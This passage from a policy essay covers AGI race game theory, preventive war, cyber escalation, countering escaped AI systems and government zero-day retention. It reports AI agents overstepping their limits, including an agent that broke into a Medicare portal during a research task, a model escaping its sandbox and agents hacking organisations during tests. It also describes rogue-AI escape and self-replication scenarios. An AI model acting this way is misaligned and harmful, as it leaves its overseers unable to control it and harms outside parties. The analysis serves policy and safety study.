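Tan mainly studies a race to deploy AGI and finds that even the prospect of enormous damage may not restrain anyone. The formula is the same, but *V* is now the value of a working AGI, *I* is the cost of the investment, π is the chance that the system is aligned, and *D* is the damage everyone suffers if it isn't. In the extreme case, the winner takes the entire prize.

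The first to deploy has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other side gets none of the prize but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player will deploy first if *V* is greater than *I* ÷ π, however large *D* is.

With *I* at 1, π at 0.5 and *D* at 10, each side will deploy for any prize above 2, although deployment is worth its risks only above 12. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because both sides rush into a gamble that each expects to lose on. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the region would stretch from 2 to 102, because the greater harm raises the prize needed to justify deployment without making either side less willing to deploy.

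The incentive to deploy first is even stronger when a party believes it is the responsible one. Suppose A thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and B's only 50. A would then also expect deploying first to reduce everyone's risk of catastrophe. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. Here it is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1, which covers the cost of the investment, so A would deploy however small the prize. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

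This result complicates the safety case, because the state most alarmed by B's carelessness is both the most likely to sabotage B's project and the one with the strongest moral reason to finish before B. Once it has gained 24 days through sabotage, its own developers may feel obliged to use them to pull ahead.

Tan's players can only deploy or wait, though, and a defender of offensive capability could object that this leaves out sabotage, which might help. Suppose A has a 50 per cent chance of blocking B's system after B tries to deploy it. Waiting becomes less dangerous for A, because half the time it can prevent the disaster. If sabotage has no downside for A, the smallest prize that would tempt A to deploy first rises from 2 to 7, so A is more willing to wait. But if B has the same power over A, the threshold falls back to 4 and the size of the catastrophe cancels out again, so mutual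 sabotage restrains the players only by making the prize harder to win.

Tan also assumes that the race is under way and that someone will deploy. If A's waiting made B more willing to wait, A could avoid the catastrophe as well as the cost, and *D* would matter again. In an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, the choice comes before the race begins, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. The two models are reasonably compatible, and they suggest that governments should try to reach an understanding early, before either thinks the other is committed.

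One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, and in the example above the suicide region disappears if the loser can count on about 45 per cent of it. He would also make developers liable for the harm they cause, though he concedes that nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

These models leave out most of what makes real crises hard to manage. Their players know the odds and the stakes, while a real government can be badly wrong about both. Each country acts as a single player, so the models can't include a company that hides its test results from the government. They also leave out small attacks and attacks made by mistake. The formulas help show which way a change pushes, but 2.2 and 12 are not estimates of real-world values.

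### Who would start a preventive war

Political scientists who have studied the question directly have reached less pessimistic conclusions than those drawn from the models. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AGI might tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. It identifies the variables that create pressure for preventive war and uses three scenarios to explore how that pressure might lead to fighting. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. If a war did occur, they think it would more likely be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

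It makes sense that a state with AGI would be more willing to attack than one that fears losing the race. The state that fears losing would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival over something that may never happen, while the state with AGI knows what AGI is worth and may have used it to build weapons that make an attack more likely to succeed.

The safety case assumes the first kind of attacker, an outsider frightened by someone else's dangerous project. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the attacker is more likely to be a leader protecting its lead, and the target might be a careful developer in second place. An offensive capability built to stop reckless projects would work equally well for that attack.

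Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to expect peace. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or doubt that any attack would destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over what looks like harmless research. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis rather than let the balance of power shift against it. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

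Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises a later version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping quiet will leave them unprepared. Clark says most people would instantly reject keeping quiet, but he doesn't think the case against it is conclusive. Silence would also leave governments unaware of the risk of losing control of AI, which they can't guard against without taking powerful AI seriously.

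Uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear, according to a RAND abstract reprinted in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF).

### How a cyber campaign could escalate

A war could begin without a strike on a data centre. B could answer sabotage by disrupting something else that A depends on, and A would then have to work out what B intended. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise that gives some idea of how confusing this could be. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how members of two House committees took charge of American defences, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented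 Chinese cyber operations played Beijing.

The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027, with the Chinese military effectively quarantining the island. Each side had a limited number of tokens to distribute among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as software for planning logistics. A side won a target in a given move if it had placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

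The Americans first spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while railways and airports kept working. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it attacked the ports again and also attacked the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers with their customers. In the third move, it attacked undefended AI systems used to forecast demand and route cargo. By then it was corrupting the information people used to make decisions as well as interrupting services.

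The disruption was modest, but CSIS points out that leaders would lose time deciding whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. A government in that position might assume the worst. If it had sabotaged a Chinese AI project the week before, it would also have to consider whether the blocked ports were retaliation or the start of an invasion.

The exercise can't show whether American offensive capability would have made things better or worse, because the American team's job was to defend. An agent trained on past Chinese operations will also tend to produce attacks that resemble them. The fight was about Taiwan, where the two countries' interests have clashed for decades. The exercise does suggest that sabotage could harm ports and freight companies that have no part in AI.

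### The CNAS report and its headlines

A few sentences about intervention can alarm people long before anyone builds a weapon. The August 2026 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes is a useful example because its recommendations are public and can be compared with the coverage. Stokes supposes, without predicting a date, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what the United States and China would do.

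CNAS makes nine recommendations, including the exercise in intervening against a Chinese AGI effort and the preparations to steal the technology. It also recommends opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, keeping American technology from helping China's AI development, and cushioning the effects of AGI on American society. Stokes wants policymakers to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination rather than choose one. He also lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control among the ways AGI could alter the balance of power.

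None of the nine recommends an attack, though readers of Wilkins's article could easily have thought otherwise. Everhem's *Why Washington Is Plotting Extreme Moves to Beat China to AGI* took up a similar theme and said that security agencies were cataloguing the locations of data centres overseas. Its title describes a government plot, which is very different from a think tank proposing an exercise.

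But a Chinese official who ignored the headlines and read the recommendation would still have reason to worry. The recommendation concerns stopping China from developing AGI, whether or not the Chinese project is reckless. Together with the advice on theft, it describes a country that would stop its rival if it could and otherwise copy it. That is a competitive strategy, perhaps a sensible one, rather than a policy for making AI safe. Anyone who wants China to believe in a safety motive would have to word the recommendation differently.

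Rehearsing such a crisis is fairly ordinary. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise in which players were told that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They discussed what this meant for American security and recommended a response to the president. But foreign officials see the title of such an exercise, not any second thoughts the players have.

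Diplomacy could reduce the damage. When the American and Chinese leaders met in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks on AI. Washington could use it to explain which kinds of project it fears and why. It could also propose a joint exercise in responding to an AI system that had escaped human control, which would be much easier to present as a safety measure.

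### Strategies that depend less on attack

If a strong offensive capability frightens rivals, a state might seek safety by other means. The AGI Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose borrows from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. In the first-strike formula, the strategy lowers the enemy's chance of success. Cutting that chance from 0.9 to 0.5 in the earlier example would raise the prize needed to justify an attack from about 2.2 to 12.

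Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to avoid war, not to win the race or slow it down. Better defences wouldn't stop a training run that its engineers can't control. The strategy could also frighten China if only the United States adopted it. Beijing might see an American project that nobody could sabotage as the last stage before domination, and tools for countering Chinese weapons could look like preparations to disarm China. A Chinese attack would be less likely to succeed, but China's leaders would have more reason to fear the consequences of holding back.

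Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a broad effort to make society harder to damage. Like Rideout, it aims to convince potential attackers that they could not escape retaliation. Mazarr expects the greatest dangers to come from an accumulation of smaller threats, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen or a model that causes harm on its own. Bombing another country's data centres would do little about most of these, whereas secure infrastructure and disaster planning would help regardless of who or what caused the harm.

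Mazarr's strategy depends heavily on gradual progress. If advantages in biology, weapons and industry arrive years apart, neither country faces a single moment when it must attack or submit. Mazarr concedes that a sudden threshold could change this, though he thinks his measures would still absorb some of the shock. The intelligence explosion that Rendall and colleagues describe would be such a threshold. Mazarr also recommends that the United States keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. If China follows the same advice, both countries will keep racing, though perhaps with less hostility.

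Promises might address the fear directly. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They say that convincing them would serve American interests, because a preventive war would do great harm even to a country likely to win it. This has some precedent, since the United States at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of victory.

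Spending a fortune to show that it is peaceful won't necessarily help the United States. A country that secretly planned to dominate the world would be willing to spend at least as much, because avoiding a preventive war would be worth even more to it than to a peaceful country. It could pay, wait for its AI to mature and then break its word. Patell and Guest therefore prefer penalties that fall only on a country that breaks its promise. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow and lose them if it turned on its rivals. The deposit would have to be enormous. In the earlier illustration, a government valued success at $10 trillion, so the threat of losing $500 billion would not stop it.

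Patell and Guest give two reasons promises about superintelligence are hard to believe. A penalty that seems severe today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. And the people who make a promise may leave office or change their minds once domination becomes possible.

They also consider building the restraint into the AI systems themselves, so that the systems would refuse to help undermine another country. Other governments would have to verify both that the known systems would refuse and that no secret ones existed. The refusal would also have to persist in every later generation of AI. Developers don't know how to guarantee that, and trying could be dangerous, because nobody could correct a system whose aims can't be changed. A measure that reassured China might therefore increase the risk of losing control of the systems.

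Partial reassurance may still be enough. China doesn't know whether superintelligence would bring decisive power, whether the United States will get it first, or whether Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Promises only have to lower China's fear below the point at which war seems worthwhile. In the earlier example, a state with a 50% chance of a successful attack would strike out of fear alone if it expected to lose more than 6 by waiting. Promises that cut the expected loss from 7 to 5 would remove that motive, even if the state still didn't trust its rival much.

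Patell and Guest add that a country with a record of restraint is easier to believe. If A's officials sabotage B's training run and B finds out, they will have a harder time persuading any government that A will leave it alone once A has the more powerful AI. They could overlook this drawback when they count the days that sabotage would gain them.

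## Disabling AI systems that have escaped human control

B's government would resent an attack on one of its leading AI companies, but it might welcome help against an AI system that had escaped from that company. Suppose the company finishes its training run and, as its engineers feared, the model copies itself onto computers in several countries and steals money to rent more. Nobody in B can stop it, but A may be able to. A's motive for stopping it would have little to do with rivalry, because B wants the system gone as much as A does.

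The need to disable escaped AI systems is the strongest argument for offensive tools that doesn't involve holding a rival back, and it rests on firmer facts than the argument for sabotage. To justify sabotaging a training run, A has to predict that the finished model will be dangerous, and the sabotage helps only if someone makes good use of a few weeks' delay. Disabling a system that is already stealing and spreading requires no such prediction, and it does good however people use the time.

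### Who can reach the system

Whether A needs offensive tools depends on where the system is running. If it is on the developer's own servers, the developer can disconnect them or switch them off. A government might need a law that lets it order this and a contact at the company it can reach at any hour, but it doesn't need hackers. If the company refuses and B's government backs it, A is dealing with a dangerous project that has an owner, and all the objections to sabotage apply again.

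The system might instead be running on rented computers at a cloud provider that is willing to help. The provider can suspend the account, cut the machines' connections and keep a copy for investigators. But the provider has to know which machines to look at, so a tip from A's intelligence service could help more than anything A's hackers could do.

A state clearly needs offensive tools only when an escaped AI system has spread across machines whose owners cannot or will not help. Some owners won't know it is there, some won't be able to remove it, and some will live under a government that refuses to cooperate. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) considers self-sustaining rogue agents a more speculative risk than agents people use as tools, but warns that rogue agents could be extremely difficult to detect and counter.

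A few uncooperative owners could undo much of everyone else's work. In an invented example, a rogue system is running on 10,000 machines, and the number doubles every week if nobody intervenes. Willing owners clean 95 per cent of the machines, which leaves 500. The system then returns to its old size after

time gained = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of machines left)

= 1 week × log₂(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 4.3 weeks

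Cleaning 99 per cent of the machines would gain about 6.6 weeks. Owners could gain more time by also fixing the weakness that let the system in, so that it couldn't return to the machines they had cleaned. But it would keep running on the other 500 machines. If those are all in one country whose government won't help, A has to persuade that government, break into the machines, or live with the danger.

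### Three last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the most extreme version of this problem, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is an imminent threat to humanity and the American government. He examines three responses that the United States might conceivably carry out alone, worldwide and at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

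One option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue and delete them. Vermeer's main worry about the hunter/killer is that it might need as much independence as the rogue to beat it, in which case its makers could lose control of it too. However, its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue would have to find computers to steal. That advantage might make up for the restrictions that kept the hunter/killer under control. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue more generally in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation and physics.

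An off switch would let people remove the vermin once the crisis was over. Vermeer treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

Shutting down the internet would contain a rogue AI without destroying it. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of those places, plus private links and satellites, and he thinks disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible. The address system looks more manageable, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its core servers are headquartered in the United States. But it mainly translates memorable names into numerical addresses, which a capable AI could use directly. A shutdown might therefore harm banks, emergency services and the officials fighting the AI more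 than it harms the AI.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(0.10 × 150 million) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

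Nobody knows how much damage the electromagnetic pulse from even these explosions would do. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities would be relatively well shielded. The power grid would be more exposed, so people might lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight any AI systems that survived. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

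Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He doubts that the pulse is viable, and he expects an internet shutdown to be incomplete and very harmful. He thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two, but it is highly speculative. He therefore considers prevention paramount, and thinks countries should plan together in advance so they can respond quickly at a local level.

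His conclusion applies only to the worst emergencies, so it doesn't rule out a modest tool for removing a rogue system from a few hundred machines. But it is a reason to doubt that a state could build a weapon now and rely on it to save everyone in such an emergency later.

### Working out who attacked

Before officials could use any of these tools, they would have to establish that they were facing a rogue AI. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, each time with different players acting as cabinet officials advising the president. In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

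During the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while working closely with it, so they first needed to determine who was responsible. They also looked for steps that would make sense regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

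By the second turn every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but the players were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also thought the United States should set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before any crisis.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work. Each session lasted two hours, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the scenario's designers had decided in advance that a rogue AI was to blame. The conflict between the two responses seems real, though, and offensive tools could make it worse. If A released a hunter/killer AI onto computers in B, B's officials would find foreign software breaking into their networks during an attack they couldn't yet explain, and many would conclude that A was behind the whole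 attack. A might prevent this by warning B over the back channel, if B believed the warning.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of its public models. The Australian government didn't find out about the break-in until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had viewed patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

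Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
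| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | 92 |

Force would have achieved nothing here. The agent was OpenAI's own, so OpenAI was the obvious one to stop it. An Australian unit able to attack OpenAI's computers would have known nothing about the breach for 83 days, so it would have had no reason to attack.

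Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Australia also plans to create an AI regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026).

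A reporting rule would have removed only part of the delay. Suppose a law had required OpenAI to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach. If the company discovered it on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the event. OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach for most of those 57 days, so closer monitoring of its own agents would have helped more. Services Australia could also have watched its mailbox more carefully.

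As far as OpenAI could tell, the agent left nothing running on the portal, so the incident doesn't show how a government would cope with a scattered system. But such a system could start as a single copy, and at the weekly doubling in the earlier example, that copy would become about 3,700 if nobody reported it for 83 days. With an early warning, a developer might only need to switch off a few servers. If the warning came late, several governments would have to search for thousands of machines.

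### Let the provider act first

In *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), Roberto Baldoni, a former head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, proposes dividing responsibility according to who controls the machines. Governments would decide in advance when a company may intervene against an AI agent on its own systems, and what it may do. The company could then revoke the agent's access, isolate it or suspend it without waiting for an official. Public authorities would lead any action beyond those limits, and entering an adversary's or a third country's network would always require a government's authorisation. Baldoni sees the same principle in the August 2026 memorandum on foreign cybercrime, which keeps private operations under public authority.

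This order is sensible. The provider already has access, so it can move faster than a government and doesn't have to break into anything. Baldoni's measures are also narrow and reversible. If the provider suspends a harmless agent by mistake, a customer loses a few hours of work, which is much less serious than an unjustified attack on a foreign data centre.

But permission alone may not be enough, because a company may hesitate to suspend a paying customer or to admit that it has lost control of its own agent. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email Services Australia after recording the Medicare breach. Governments might therefore have to require companies to act in some cases, and to report what they find.

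The scheme is weakest when the AI system has spread across many machines. Baldoni wants the United States and its European allies to agree on compatible procedures for containing AI agents and sharing information, but the machines that nobody can reach may well be elsewhere. Authorisation by A's government establishes only who is responsible for an operation in B. Even if A could plead necessity under international law, B's security staff would still see an intrusion.

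### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army is already seeking AI agents with some of the abilities that Vermeer's hunter/killer would need, although it wants to use them against adversaries. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes the programme, called ECHOTRIBBLE, using documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to potential contractors. According to the documents, the programme focuses mainly on offensive missions. The agents would navigate computer networks on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or completely, or deleting them.

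Some of the records are public. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, the centre running the effort states on its website that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". In an example from the Army's slides, the software copies itself from one device to others on the same network.

The programme is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five of the companies gave presentations, and the Army and the centre chose one bid on 8 October. According to the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the planned start of work, but in October the contract was not yet in place. Pearl (2026) wrote in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* that it was far from clear that the Army had obtained any working tool.

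A supporter could argue that agents built for war would also be useful against a rogue AI, because they might be able to chase it faster than any human team. But David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have already knowingly attacked targets that nobody intended them to attack.

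Recent incidents support him. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had an ordinary research task, and AISI's agents were taking a test when they acted against real people. According to the defence news site DefenseScoop, several companies have disclosed that their agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations, including the machine-learning company Hugging Face. A military agent would start with orders to do damage and better tools for breaking in. If it picked the wrong target and kept spreading, the Army would have created the kind of system that a shutdown tool is supposed to remove.

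Krueger's objection is unsurprising because he founded Evitable, an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but researchers at the Army's Cyber Institute have a similar concern. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, describes a "control deficit", in which AI agents are changing cyber operations faster than anyone is developing the means to use them responsibly.

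The Army's best defence is that it keeps people in charge. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in August 2026 that humans were still responsible for all risk and that the command had not let any agents take risks on their own, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. He was talking about agents that hunt for intruders in the military's own network, where the Army can always switch off the machines, a safeguard it would lack in somebody else's network. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) noted that the command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

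### Could a shutdown tool work only on rogue systems?

If A tried to build a tool that removed escaped AI systems and did nothing else, the tool would have to recognise them. A developer that had lost control of a model could supply a digital fingerprint of its files, and the tool could delete only files that matched. But a rogue AI might alter its files so that they no longer matched. Thousands of people might also be using the same model legitimately, especially if its developer had released it for anyone to download. A scan of the files could not distinguish a copy that answers a dentist's emails from an identical copy that is stealing money and that nobody controls.

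Even if the tool recognized its targets perfectly, it wouldn't be limited to rogue systems, because A would choose the targets. If A can supply the fingerprint of the escaped model, it can also supply that of a new model from B's most careful developer. B can't inspect A's intentions, but it might be able to check some limits on how A uses the tool.

| Limit | What B could check | What A would give up |
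|---|---|---|
| A enters B's networks only with B's consent | Whether B consented to any intrusion that it finds | The ability to act when B refuses |
| The tool runs only after officials in both countries approve | The copy that A shows it, but not whether A has another copy without the lock | Speed, and some secrecy about how the tool works |
| The tool suspends a system and does not delete it | The state of its own machines afterwards | Certainty that the system won't restart |
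| A reports every machine it enters within a day | Whether the list matches its own records | The ability to keep its methods secret |
| A keeps no access in B's networks between emergencies | Very little, since B can't prove that there is no hidden access | Much of its speed in a crisis |

As another kind of limit, the ECHOTRIBBLE agents would self-destruct after completing their mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. If this worked, it might stop an agent from moving on to new targets. But it would also destroy evidence that B would need to find out what the agent had done, so it is a poor way to reassure anyone.

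A requirement for B's consent is the easiest limit for B to check. Although A wanted offensive tools for places where nobody would cooperate, B might cooperate here because it has its own reasons to want a rogue AI gone. If B refused, it would most likely be because it doubted that the system was really out of control, or because it suspected A of using the emergency to look around its networks. A could ease both fears by sharing its evidence and giving B the fingerprint and removal instructions, so that B's own staff could clean the machines. A could withhold the part of the tool that breaks into computers, since they wouldn't need it.

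## Keeping software and chip flaws secret for later use

A would withhold the part of the tool that breaks in, which works only while the target computers have an unfixed flaw. Spies have other ways in, such as stealing a password or bribing an employee, but a state that wants to be sure of getting into a well-defended AI developer needs a flaw that the developer doesn't know about. Security researchers call this a zero-day because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw.

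Exploits stop working when the target updates its software or replaces its machines. When RAND modelled the purchase of cyber weapons for the US Marine Corps, it had to estimate how quickly they lose their effect as an adversary's defences improve. A state that wants a dependable capability must therefore hold several flaws in reserve and keep finding new ones.

### What rival projects have in common

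Rival AI projects depend on many of the same products. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, as many American developers do. Chinese and American developers build models with PyTorch, a free software library, and run them on Linux servers. Many of those servers share firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in firmware that the American company AMI supplies to many of the world's server makers. Administrators use this firmware to control servers remotely, so an intruder who takes it over can control a server even if its other software is up to date.

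If A keeps such a flaw secret for use against the company in B, it leaves its own developers exposed, along with every hospital and bank that bought the same servers. Someone else who found the flaw could steal a powerful model's weights from a careful developer and run the model without safeguards.

An AI system might find the flaw too. Developers test dangerous models in sandboxes made largely of ordinary software, and one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from its sandbox in 2026. Any model that can find a flaw in widely used sandbox software, including the one in B, could use it to escape. A could therefore help cause the loss of control it wanted to prevent by keeping the flaw secret.

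### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or report it to the maker. It published the current rules in November 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA attack tools and, as Dark Reading (2017) reported, experts had demanded more openness. These rules, set out in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. "Equities" means the interests at stake.

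Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board. They are the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. A member of the National Security Council's staff runs the process, and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, handles the paperwork. A case goes through these steps:

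1. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The NSA's secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If any object, their experts meet to look for a compromise.
4. The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
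5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, and asks whether agencies could get the same benefit another way. It also considers how companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had kept the flaw secret. The board can also choose a middle option, such as telling people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

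The normal review process has large exemptions. A non-disclosure agreement with a contractor or foreign partner can keep a flaw out of review, and the list of exempt operations is classified. Agencies also can't submit flaws they don't know the details of. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a terrorist's iPhone but didn't buy the technical details, so it couldn't submit the flaw for review.

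Outsiders can't easily judge how well the board chooses which flaws to disclose. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which the board had first considered in earlier years, but did not say how many it kept. The board also has no member whose main job is AI safety. The Commerce Department could fill that gap, since it houses the government's centre for testing AI models. Somebody should at least ask whether a flaw would help a model escape, which the 2017 rules don't mention.

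### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing software in Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency used it for more than five years and that some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about. A former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite" because it brought in so much intelligence.

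The US National Security Agency told Microsoft about the flaw behind its EternalBlue exploit only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, a worm called WannaCry began using it to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. The United States later blamed North Korea for the worm, which infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts and led to the cancellation of about 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. Published estimates of the worldwide damage ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion or more.

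Russian military hackers released NotPetya on 27 June. It spread using EternalBlue and a second exploit stolen from the NSA, along with a tool for collecting passwords. Losses totalled about $10 billion, including about $870 million at the drug company Merck, about $400 million at FedEx and up to $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

The NSA bears only part of the blame for this. Microsoft released a fix 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but many victims hadn't installed it. NotPetya's password tool also let it reach some computers that had the fix. But if the agency had reported the flaw years earlier, users would have had years to update their machines before anyone built these worms. The stolen tool also saved other attackers the work of finding the flaw and learning to exploit it.

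### How often others find the same flaw

Much of the debate about keeping flaws secret concerns the chance that someone else will find them. Two studies measured that chance in 2017, before AI systems could find flaws at scale.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-days that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and checked how many had since become public. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found 0.87 per cent after 90 days, about 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. A flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average.

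In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure, estimating that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws are found by a second person within a year. They looked at more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, phone software and other products, and counted how often two people had reported the same one.

The studies differ partly because they counted different kinds of flaws. Herr and his co-authors used flaws that people had already reported in popular products that many researchers were examining, while Ablon and Bogart used flaws that specialists had chosen to keep, which may have been harder to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that the RAND collection was small and possibly unusual. It also noted that the collection showed how often flaws became public, whereas critics worry most about rival spies who find them and keep quiet. RAND's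 figures are probably closer to an intelligence agency's experience, but neither study could measure what rival spies knew.

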